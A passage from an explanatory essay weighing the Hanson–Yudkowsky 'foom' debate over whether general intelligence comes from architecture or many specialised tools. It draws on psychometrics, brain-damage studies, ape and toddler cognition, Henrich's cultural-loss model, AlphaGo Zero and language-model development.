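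That could mean that school improves a general faculty, or that it teaches many separate skills that the tests happen to measure. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tried to distinguish these explanations using data from about 1,000 Scots who took tests at ages 11 and 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular skills and not to *g*. This supports the tools view of what schools do, although the researchers studied only one group of people and couldn't assign schooling at random.

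Evidence from jobs has shifted in the same direction. For many years, psychologists put the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired, who tend to have similar test scores, and this makes the correlation look smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers adjust for this, but Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier adjustments had been far too large. Their revised figure was 0.31, which means general ability accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in performance rather than 26. They put the correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge.

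Job knowledge is specific, so this fits Hanson's claim about where the value lies. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* similarly argues that the best predictor of a narrow outcome is usually a test with matching content. But able people may learn job knowledge faster, in which case a knowledge test also measures some of the earlier effects of general ability. Shalizi adds that predicting success doesn't make a score a real cause. He suggests that a combined score for intelligence, fitness and good looks would probably predict success even better.

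Brain damage gives the most direct evidence on whether mental ability has separate parts. If the elements behind *g* were scattered evenly through the brain, as in the simplest reading of Thomson, the same amount of damage would have the same effect anywhere. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) tested this in 80 patients, using tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to certain frontal and parietal regions that are active during many kinds of difficult task predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language can still do arithmetic, so a person can lose one major ability and keep much of the rest.

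These results fit process overlap theory well. The brain seems to have specialised systems and a limited set of regions that many tasks need. But a region can contain more than one process, and a stroke can damage several at once. When Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) mapped *g* in 241 patients, much of the damage linked to lower *g* was in the white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions. They suggested that general intelligence depends on how well the brain brings its verbal, spatial, memory and executive systems together. If so, part of what *g* measures is architecture, which Hanson expected to matter much less than the tools.

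## What set humans apart from other apes?

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about six million years ago. Humans now number more than eight billion, while chimpanzees survive where humans leave them enough forest. In their 2008 posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky both treat the rise of humans as a precedent for one kind of mind overtaking the others, but they disagree about which other events are comparable. Hanson includes farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. Yudkowsky thinks farming "sets too low a standard" and includes only the origin of life.

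Yudkowsky thinks a fairly modest change in the design of an ape's brain made it far more general. Humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago, which is a short time for evolution to build a complicated new organ, and that is a reason to believe the change was modest. But it is long enough for thousands of small adjustments. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, so even if nearly all of these differences do nothing, there are still many that could have an effect.

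Hanson told AI Impacts that a person without culture isn't much cleverer than a chimpanzee. He thinks humans advanced rapidly because they could accumulate one another's discoveries. That requires watching what someone else does, mapping their movements onto your own body, and controlling your hands finely enough to repeat them. Speech also helps, and it required more precise control of the sounds humans made with their mouths. Hanson considers these modest improvements that together carried humans past a threshold.

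In both accounts, therefore, small changes to an ape led to an enormous gain in power. They differ on how much of that gain depends on learning from others. A human with nobody to learn from should still be much better than a chimpanzee at solving new problems if Yudkowsky is right, but only slightly better if Hanson is.

### Toddlers and apes

Psychologists can't raise children without culture, but they can test children who haven't had much of it yet. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, and to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing amounts and using a stick as a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze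 and working out what a person was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better on both kinds.

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of trials right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, and both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 per cent. The chimpanzees beat the children at three physical tasks: combining quantities, following a reward as it changed places, and raking in food with a stick. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a prize out of a tube. The children copied her, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube, according to a news release, *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

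This looks like what Hanson would expect, because the children had much better tools for learning from others but differed little from the chimpanzees elsewhere. But the toddlers matched, at physical tasks, chimpanzees who were ten years old on average, even though the toddlers had barely started learning about the physical world. A faster general learner might get exactly these scores at that age. Herrmann and colleagues expect children's later advantages to come mostly from what they absorb from other people, but they tested the children at only one age, so their results can't separate faster learning from better teaching.

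The comparison may also be unfair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists five ways the apes and children differed in this study and others like it: where they were tested, their earlier experience with the task, how they were recruited, the procedure, and their age. Children, unlike most captive apes, grow up around people who often point at things. In an earlier experiment where subjects used a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the children beat the apes on average, but the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues found that apes raised in a similar way scored much like Herrmann's children on tasks from the same battery.

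These results weaken the case for an inborn social advantage and strengthen the case for culture, because they suggest that a human upbringing helps even an ape a lot. Some inborn difference must remain, since no ape has learned a language as fully as an ordinary child.

Herrmann's tests may not measure general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports giving the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did nearly as well as the apes despite having much smaller brains. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at tool use and some spatial tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens matched great apes on a similar set of tests. If the tests barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that their general abilities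 are equal.

The social difference between humans and other apes may come from how their infants develop. Human babies are alert long before they can get around, so they spend months watching their caregivers, while young chimpanzees can go off and explore. In *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, Moore (2025) discusses a hypothesis that this early difference leaves humans with a lasting habit of learning from others. If so, slower motor development was one cause of human culture, even though Hanson's list includes better motor control.

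Social learning and general ability may not be separate either. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is fairly sociable in the wild, with those of the Bornean species, which is more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. Animals that can learn from others benefit more from a brain that learns well, so culture may have favoured better general learning. If so, Hanson could be right that culture started the human take-off, and Yudkowsky could be right that evolution then improved general ability.

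### Skills that isolated groups lost

People who lose part of their culture provide another test of how much an unaided brain can do. In one case collected by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, an epidemic in the 1820s struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, so they could no longer hunt caribou or catch many fish. They needed these tools and had seen some of them in use, but they went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools again.

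Tasmania is Henrich's best-known case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia at least 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish but stopped doing both several thousand years before the Europeans came.

Henrich's 2004 model explains how this can happen to people with perfectly good brains. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a lucky few turn out better than the original. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by

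Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Suppose β is 1 and the group has 100 people, so the second term is 5.18. Skill then falls by 0.12 each generation if α is 5.3 and rises by 0.18 if α is 5.0. Making people about 6 per cent better at copying turns a slow loss into a gain that continues until something outside the model stops it. A larger population has the same effect. With 4,000 people the second term is 8.87, so the group can improve a skill with an α of 8 but will gradually lose one with an α of 9.

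This is Hanson's threshold in mathematical form. Nobody in the model gets a new faculty, and the first generation past the threshold is hardly better than the one before. Hanson likewise writes in his Overcoming Bias post *General Evolvable Brains* that the key event in early human history changed how fast abilities grew, but not their immediate level. Small steps in the underlying tools can therefore produce an abrupt change in power, as with the thresholds for whole jobs.

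Archaeologists dispute how well the model fits history. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that the societies with more people had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider evidence doesn't support a link between population and complexity. And the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because hunting seals was more productive.

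Even the Tasmanians, who had language, fire and boats, were far more capable than any other ape. These cases show that people can't easily reinvent a kayak, but they don't show that an individual human brain is close to a chimpanzee's. Deaf children in Nicaragua are evidence that it isn't. Most had no sign language until schools brought them together from the late 1970s, and within a couple of decades they had created one with its own grammar. No other apes have done anything similar. But the children created it together, and each new intake made it more systematic, so the language is also an example of culture accumulating.

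### A bigger ape brain

Hanson says that human and chimpanzee brains look much the same in fine detail, and neuron counts support this. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes a counting method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel began using in 2003. Detergent turns the brain into a soup by breaking down its cells, but leaves their nuclei whole. Researchers mix the soup evenly, count the nuclei in a small sample, and multiply to estimate the total.

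By this method, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The cerebral cortex holds 19 per cent of them, which is within the range of 12 to 25 per cent that *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives for most mammals. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the human brain follows every scaling rule known for primates and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

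The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that it could be from 61 to 99 billion, though even 61 billion would be about twice the usual figure for the other great apes. The total alone isn't enough to explain ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

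The idea that the human brain is a scaled-up ape brain is a problem for both men. If tripling the neurons explains most of the difference between humans and other apes, Yudkowsky's claim that better design matters more than greater size loses its main example. But adding neurons nearly everywhere could improve every tool at once, which looks more like a boost to a general learner than a few improvements to copying and speech. We can also learn very little about wiring from neuron counts, just as we can't tell which programs a computer runs by counting its transistors.

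More detailed comparisons have found few large differences. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues examined more than half a million cell nuclei from one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. They found nearly the same cell types in all five, and only a few hundred genes whose pattern of activity was specific to humans.

Small genetic changes can have widespread effects, however. *SRGAP2C*, a gene that only humans have, arose when an older gene was accidentally copied between two and three million years ago. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with this gene had more connections between neurons in the cortex and were better at learning to tell sensations apart. A small change that improves circuits over much of the brain is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky's reading requires, although better learning on one task in mice is far from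 general intelligence. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* sets out an older hypothesis, which attributes much of the growth in primate brains to extra copies of one short stretch of DNA. More copies of the same sequence would fit a brain that grew without much redesign.

More than one cause may have set humans apart from other apes. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain growth as the result of many cycles that reinforced one another, some within a single body and others across generations. It may be that neither brains nor culture came first.

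### Spare parts

Hanson still has to explain how a collection of specific tools could cope with new activities such as farming and algebra. He relies on comparing the brain to a single-celled organism, which copes with many environments by keeping a surplus of enzymes, even though this takes a lot of resources.

Hanson illustrates the value of spare parts with electronic circuits that have four inputs, four outputs and some logic gates in between. He says four gates can produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, but that evolution needs about 16 to find new mappings easily. Four gates can't produce most of the mappings, because there are 16¹⁶ of them, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and at most 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to wire four two-input gates. But his point about spare parts still holds. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to wire 16 gates, so an average mapping has an enormous number of possible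 circuits, and evolution can drift from one to another until it comes across something useful.

Hanson thinks evolution put resources into a surplus of mental tools rather than committing to one good design for the brain. It could commit to one design for the skeleton, which has no spare bones waiting for a new use, because bodies face fairly predictable demands. Evolution can search for good combinations of mental tools over many generations, and a person can search during one lifetime. A culture can search faster than genes can by spreading whichever combinations work. Reading, which joins vision to speech, would be one such combination.

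Hanson lists several facts that fit this view. Young brains start with a great many connections and prune them. People activate smaller areas of the brain as they get better at a task. When part of the brain is damaged, other parts can often take over, and some people do well after losing half their brain. But a general learner would also explain these facts. For example, engineers can remove most of the connections from many artificial neural networks after training without much loss, even though those networks began with no stock of carefully made tools.

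The analogy also doesn't explain why humans took off and chimpanzees didn't, since chimpanzees presumably have a similar surplus. Hanson relies on the threshold for reliable copying to explain that difference.

### Could it happen again with AI?

If culture set humans apart, it may have been a gain that could happen only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a step from zero to one, because a species can't acquire language and accumulating culture for the first time twice. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, so the first species to overcome this limit was bound to advance much faster than the others. AI developers don't face that limit, because they can copy data and trained models.

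Richard Ngo made a similar case in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. In a written summary, he names three differences between humans and chimpanzees: bigger brains, a range of small adaptations that make infants attend to language and copy others, and a rich culture to grow up in. He thinks chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but that evolution never selected them for skills like farming or engineering. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human culture from the start, so later systems can't improve greatly by discovering it.

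In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that AI would lack this factor but expected others to replace it. People might be able to run more and more of an AI, whereas human brains can't grow at will or merge with one another. Ngo replied that it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power after training. That objection was reasonable in 2021 but became much weaker from 2024, when developers began releasing language models that get better answers by reasoning for longer.

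Yudkowsky also thinks a complicated history usually contains thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth future for AI only because they don't know the details yet. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Ngo's summary, suggested that one threshold might lie in error rates. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that makes a mistake on 5 per cent of steps completes the plan less than 1 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent error rate it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and with a 0.1 per cent error rate about 90 per cent of the time. A steady fall in errors could therefore make an AI suddenly useful for long projects, just as slightly better copying made culture possible.

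Ngo answered that people will do the steps an AI can't yet manage, so its usefulness should rise gradually until it can do them all. Early humans had nobody to do this for them. Ngo said that if another intelligent species had already developed a culture, humans could have learned from it and would have developed more gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that people would combine their own work with whatever AI could do, but he expected them to take the easy profits without changing much of the economy until AI could work without people.

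Ngo seems right that AI can't repeat the particular step humans took, but a system can inherit a culture without adding to it. A language model learns from more writing than anyone could read, but what it works out for one user is usually lost unless a person or another program saves it. If copies of a model began to reliably share their discoveries and build on them, they could cross a threshold much like Henrich's, with far larger numbers and much shorter generations than humans had.

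Yudkowsky and Ngo also drew different lessons from how recently humans appeared. Yudkowsky said that humanity is the species that finds it "barely possible to do science", because a species that could have managed with less intelligence would have done science first. Ngo thought humans were instead barely capable of civilisation, since people can improve a plough by tinkering but would never discover relativity that way. On either view, the first species to cross a threshold is likely to be only just past it, so human ability is a poor guide to how capable a mind can be.

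### What would change their minds

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if researchers found a "really big architectural difference" between human and ape brains, or some new fundamental capability. He suggested abstraction as a candidate. People talk about abstract things in ways other animals don't, but he believes all brains have long been organised from the concrete to the abstract. He would want to know whether humans have extra machinery that lets them do more with abstraction.

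A less dramatic finding could also support Yudkowsky's view. If one small change made an animal quicker to learn many unrelated things, including things it had to work out alone, that would be hard to explain on the tools view. On the other side, Ngo predicts that if humans raised chimpanzees that had a human child's urge to copy and cooperate, the chimpanzees could do a range of paid jobs, mostly manual labour but perhaps also operating machinery. Some chimpanzees have been raised in human families, and one of them, Washoe, learned some signs. Ngo finds the results moderately impressive but very uncertain. Nobody knows how to give a chimpanzee a child's urge to copy and cooperate, so his prediction is hard to test.

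Yudkowsky's account is even harder to test, because he hasn't said which change in the brain he means. He told Ngo that he has a more detailed picture of general intelligence than he will publish, since a correct description would help people build it.

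## Have simple general methods replaced special-purpose programs in AI?

AI offers a cleaner test of architecture than apes do, because developers know exactly what they changed between versions of a program. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about one such change. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go.

An earlier version had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned first from thousands of human games, and its designers gave it a few hand-made features, facts about a position that help in judging it. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner, and it played fast random games from the current position to see who tended to win. The new version dropped the human games, the features and the random games, and merged the two networks into one (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

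AlphaGo Zero's network takes the position of the stones as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches ahead by trying high-probability moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. It spends more of the search on moves that continue to score well.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 10 per cent. The search looks at 1,000 continuations, finds that A loses a large group of stones, and spends 700 of them on B. The program probably plays B, and training then adjusts the network so that it will give B something closer to 70 per cent in similar positions. The next search starts from a better network and so finds better moves again. Apart from a term that discourages extreme values, training tries to minimise

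(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and *v* is the network's prediction of that result. For each move, π is the move's share of the search and *p* is the probability the network gave it. The program plays both sides of every game, so it always has an opponent of its own strength.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. Discover reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. After 21 days it overtook AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had beaten the world's best players. *Truth from Zero* (2017) gives its final rating as 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human.

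AlphaGo Zero still had some help from its designers, who gave it the rules of Go and the symmetries of the board, and chose a kind of network that suits grids. Go is also unlike most jobs, because it has a limited number of moves, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that accumulated knowledge and parts supplied by many specialised companies would stop any one laboratory from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge, and its design had fewer parts. Yudkowsky had once told Hanson that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought Go had proved him right.

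The speed of the progress also impressed Yudkowsky. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in playing people. He lost money betting against it. He had thought gains this fast would probably need an AI that improved itself, but AlphaGo Zero's designers got them by improving and simplifying the program.

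The ratings support only part of this. The version that beat Lee was rated about 3,700 and Master about 4,800, so roughly three quarters of the gain came before DeepMind dropped the human games. Silver and Hassabis credit the gain in power mainly to a change of algorithm, which supports the case for architecture but doesn't show that human knowledge had been holding the program back. A separate comparison is better evidence of that, because DeepMind's researchers found that the self-taught player overtook one trained on human games within 24 hours, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

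The three days of training also included 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. Training of this kind can still leave weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for them in KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses much the same method. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, largely by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones joined in a ring. A good amateur learned the trick and also beat KataGo.

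Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool like sorting or linear regression, and that adding one such tool was no reason to think the next would be the last one needed. His claim that architecture wasn't the key applied to systems that do a broad range of work, and he agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool with one job. As in 2016, he thought a program as narrow as a single product was weak evidence about general AI.

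This is fair, but AlphaGo Zero also removed several tools and did better without them, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out. Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing overall, said he would change his mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. One Go program couldn't show that. The simplification would have to happen repeatedly, with each new method taking over the work of systems that people had built by hand.

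In his last reply, Hanson wrote that one big gain in AI research shouldn't much change your estimate of AI progress, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence, as would unusually uneven citations among recent machine learning papers.

Suppose a gain that size has a 30 per cent chance of occurring in a given period if AI is unusually lumpy, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing one such gain triples the odds that AI is unusually lumpy. Seeing two multiplies the odds by nine, but only if the gains are independent.

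The next result came within two months but wasn't independent, because *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more generic version of the same method, called AlphaZero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero needed only the rules to learn a new game, whereas adapting earlier chess programs to any other task took a lot of human work. But DeepMind trained it separately for each game, and the network that had learned chess couldn't play Go. AlphaZero was therefore a general learning method, though only for games, and each network it produced was a narrow tool.

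### One model for many language tasks

Language is a better second case because the work is much broader and the methods were different. Until 2016, Google's translation service ran on a statistical system that matched phrases between languages. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research group, said in 2017 that the neural network that replaced it needed 500 lines of code, compared with 500,000 for the old system. The 500 lines relied on a large software library, so the real reduction was smaller.

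That network could only translate. Separate systems summarised articles, answered questions about them, and judged whether reviews were favourable. Each had its own training examples and often its own design. Many also relied on other programs to label parts of speech or work out which person "she" referred to.

A language model learns from a single task, predicting the next word or piece of a word in ordinary text. The ability to multiply helps it continue "300 grams for four people, so for six you need", and French vocabulary helps it continue "the French for cheese is". Some web pages contain an article followed by "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a summary, so a model has to summarise to predict those pages well. Nobody has to collect examples for each of these tasks, because the text already contains them.

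In 2019 OpenAI got its GPT-2 model to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR" at the end, but the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3, released a year later, had essentially the same design with more than 100 times as many parameters. Given a few worked examples in its instructions and no further training, it scored 71.8 on a set of language-understanding tests. BERT, an earlier model, had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning for each test, and the best fine-tuned systems scored 89.0.

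Further training and larger models closed most of that gap. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, human judges put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, among the best systems for most of the language pairs. A translation company built one of the strongest specialised entries from one of Meta's general models.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own view was. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed in order to generalise, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. He also concluded that if systems can reach human level through scale alone, without improving themselves, the world could spend some time with AI at that level before any foom began, which weakens his original forecast.

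In 2017, Yudkowsky thought Hanson might fall back on the assumption that the real world, unlike Go, contains a vast number of facts that people took centuries to collect and that an AI couldn't absorb quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Language models are evidence against it, because within months they take in much of what people have written.

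Language models, however, learn from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without. People pay for textbooks and well-written code to train them on, so our accumulated skills must be worth something. Ngo's argument that AI starts with the culture humans had to build fits this case better than Yudkowsky's arguments about Go.

So a second simple method replaced many special-purpose systems, and it had little in common with the first beyond neural networks and heavy computing. That favours Yudkowsky's view of methods. It is less clear that this was the second sudden gain Hanson asked for, because language models improved over several years and releases.

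### Hanson's later view

Hanson has only partly conceded to Yudkowsky. In *Foom Update*, from May 2022, he agrees that recent systems use fairly simple architectures and algorithms, and that their performance and range are impressive. He also accepts that architecture has a "substantial influence" on how well they work, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. But he thought these systems were weak evidence about foom, because they did essentially nothing to examine or improve themselves and because the best was only a little better than the second and third best.

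His point about self-improvement is out of date, since AI developers now use their models to write much of their software. His other point is about who gets ahead, and doesn't depend on how simple the systems are. If a simple design is also easy to copy, simplicity may even help rivals keep up. Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that only DeepMind's special chips and expertise kept others from building AlphaGo Zero, and by May 2018 Facebook had released a similar program for anyone to use.

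By March 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson was answering a stronger claim from some people that a model trained to predict text could match humans at almost everything, given enough data and hardware. In a note added to *AI Risk, Again*, he replies that this wouldn't be enough for such a system to outgrow the world quickly. To even try, it would have to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and it might still fail. This position is narrower than his 2008 one because it no longer relies on a broad system being too complicated to come from a simple method, although he doesn't say that such a system could.

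Hanson made a more general argument in his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*. He writes that three kinds of technology are rare: very lumpy advances, where large gains arrive at once; technologies that improve abilities broadly; and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long. If each property describes one technology in ten and they are independent, only one in a thousand has all three. A reader objected that the first two tend to occur together. If half of all broadly useful technologies arrive in a lump, the figure rises to one in 200. Language models clearly have the second property, so Hanson's argument now depends on the other two.

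In a later debate, Hanson said that human-level AI could take a century, judging by how slowly machines have replaced workers, according to his opponent's account, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. The opponent prefers to track how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them. Job replacement has the advantage of measuring something people pay for, but it's an odd choice given Hanson's theory. If most jobs need many tools at once, job replacement would stay low until late and then rise quickly.

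### The bitter lesson and Deep Blue

In a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), generalised from cases like Go. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress then levels off and general methods that can use far more computing power overtake these programs. He named two such methods, search and learning, and thought they do better in the end because computing keeps getting cheaper. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had hoped that programs built on their own understanding would do best.

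One of his examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. Deep Blue used special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. But Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, points out that it also judged positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature concerned rooks, which are worth more on a column with no pawns in their way. If the pawn in a rook's way could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half of that extra value, because such a pawn blocks the rook less. The machine's designers said that this rule was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. They had added many other features after studying games that earlier versions lost.

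Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating its practice games. Each chip could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do about one trillion a second, though its operations were more precise. It would have needed around 200 years to do the chips' four hours of work. Beating Deep Blue takes less skill than beating Stockfish, but even a tenth of the work would have taken the supercomputer 20 years.

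Sutton's "ultimately" therefore leaves the timing open, which matters to anyone forecasting progress. A general method may win in the long run and still be useless for the next ten years. Nielsen also mentions problems where built-in knowledge still helps a great deal. Some calculations in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Otherwise, a network may need vastly more data to learn those symmetries.

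The best Go and chess programs also combine general learning with game-specific techniques, though most of their judgement is now learned. KataGo learns Go from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, but its inventor, David Wu, reported in 2019 that it needed about a fiftieth of the computing of comparable programs. Much of the reduction came from improvements that would work for other problems, and Go-specific techniques added more. Stockfish, a chess program that AlphaZero had beaten, gained a small neural network in 2020, and its developers removed the last of its hand-written rules for judging positions in 2024. They kept a fast search tuned to chess, and Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since.

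Nielsen also objects that Sutton considers only problems that people call AI. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system, and human mathematical ideas have contributed more to factoring large numbers than faster computers have. Since he wrote, language models have become able to write programs of this kind. These programs are still conventional code, with one part for each job, so a general learner can produce more narrow tools.

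### What goes into a present system

The design of a language model fits on a few pages. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has published nanoGPT, a small version for teaching that defines the network in about 300 lines of code. GPT-3 consists mostly of one block of calculations repeated 96 times. Measured by the length of its design, GPT-3 is much simpler than Deep Blue and simpler than almost any program used in an office.

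Developers need far more than those 300 lines to produce a good model. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is one of the fuller public accounts of the work involved. Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, its engineers removed duplicates at several levels and used other models to pick out the better pages. They ran experiments to choose the mixture, which was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. They then gave the model six rounds of further training on examples and on people's preferences between answers. They chose a fairly standard architecture and credited their gains mainly to better data and more training.

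Training a model to follow instructions can matter more than its size. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on instructions that people had written and on people's rankings of the models' answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had no more knowledge than the original, but it had learned to do what the user asked.

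The amount of task-specific detail in training has kept growing. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* argues that although one model serves many purposes, improving its knowledge is more piecemeal than most people realise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes part of that process, a supply chain of companies that build training environments. These are practice versions of particular jobs, scored automatically. One might teach an AI to navigate a website, and another to build a financial model in Excel.

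This looks a lot like Hanson's economy, with many firms each supplying a small part. Patel thinks it undermines the claim that human-level AI is close, because if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them Excel beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, they still lack an ability that every new employee has. The first half of this argument is too strong. A company might pay for Excel training now because customers want it this year, just as a firm may train a clerk who could have learned the job alone.

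Developers have also continued to simplify their methods, sometimes in the same project where they add new stages. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which it had trained to reason by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers to problems such as mathematics and coding, without first showing it worked examples. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but abandoned it, partly because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the version intended for users, DeepSeek added worked examples, a second round of rewards and about 800,000 selected training samples.

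Once a model is in use, it is part of a larger system that also includes ordinary software. It may use a calculator for long sums, a search engine for recent facts and a compiler to check its code. Other programs control which files it can read, what it may change and when it stops. Some systems generate several answers and use another model to pick the best.

Hanson's argument holds only if all this detail is expensive as well as plentiful. A model learns French, cookery and contract law in the same training run, so each adds very little to the developer's costs. But building an environment for a particular job takes people time and money. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on general training and needs 1,000 environments. At $1 million each, the environments cost $1 billion and make up 91 per cent of the total, so the system is a collection of expensive parts. At $20,000 each, they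 cost $20 million, and general training makes up most of the total. The price will probably fall as models get better at writing environments, and fewer will be needed if practice at one job helps with others.

### Which part of Hanson's claim held up?

Hanson claimed that reasonable architectures differ little in effect, and that a broad system needs a lot of detail whatever its architecture. One of these claims has held up better than the other.

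The first is still roughly true among variants of the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most made no meaningful difference. Meta's choice of a standard design for Llama 3 is consistent with this.

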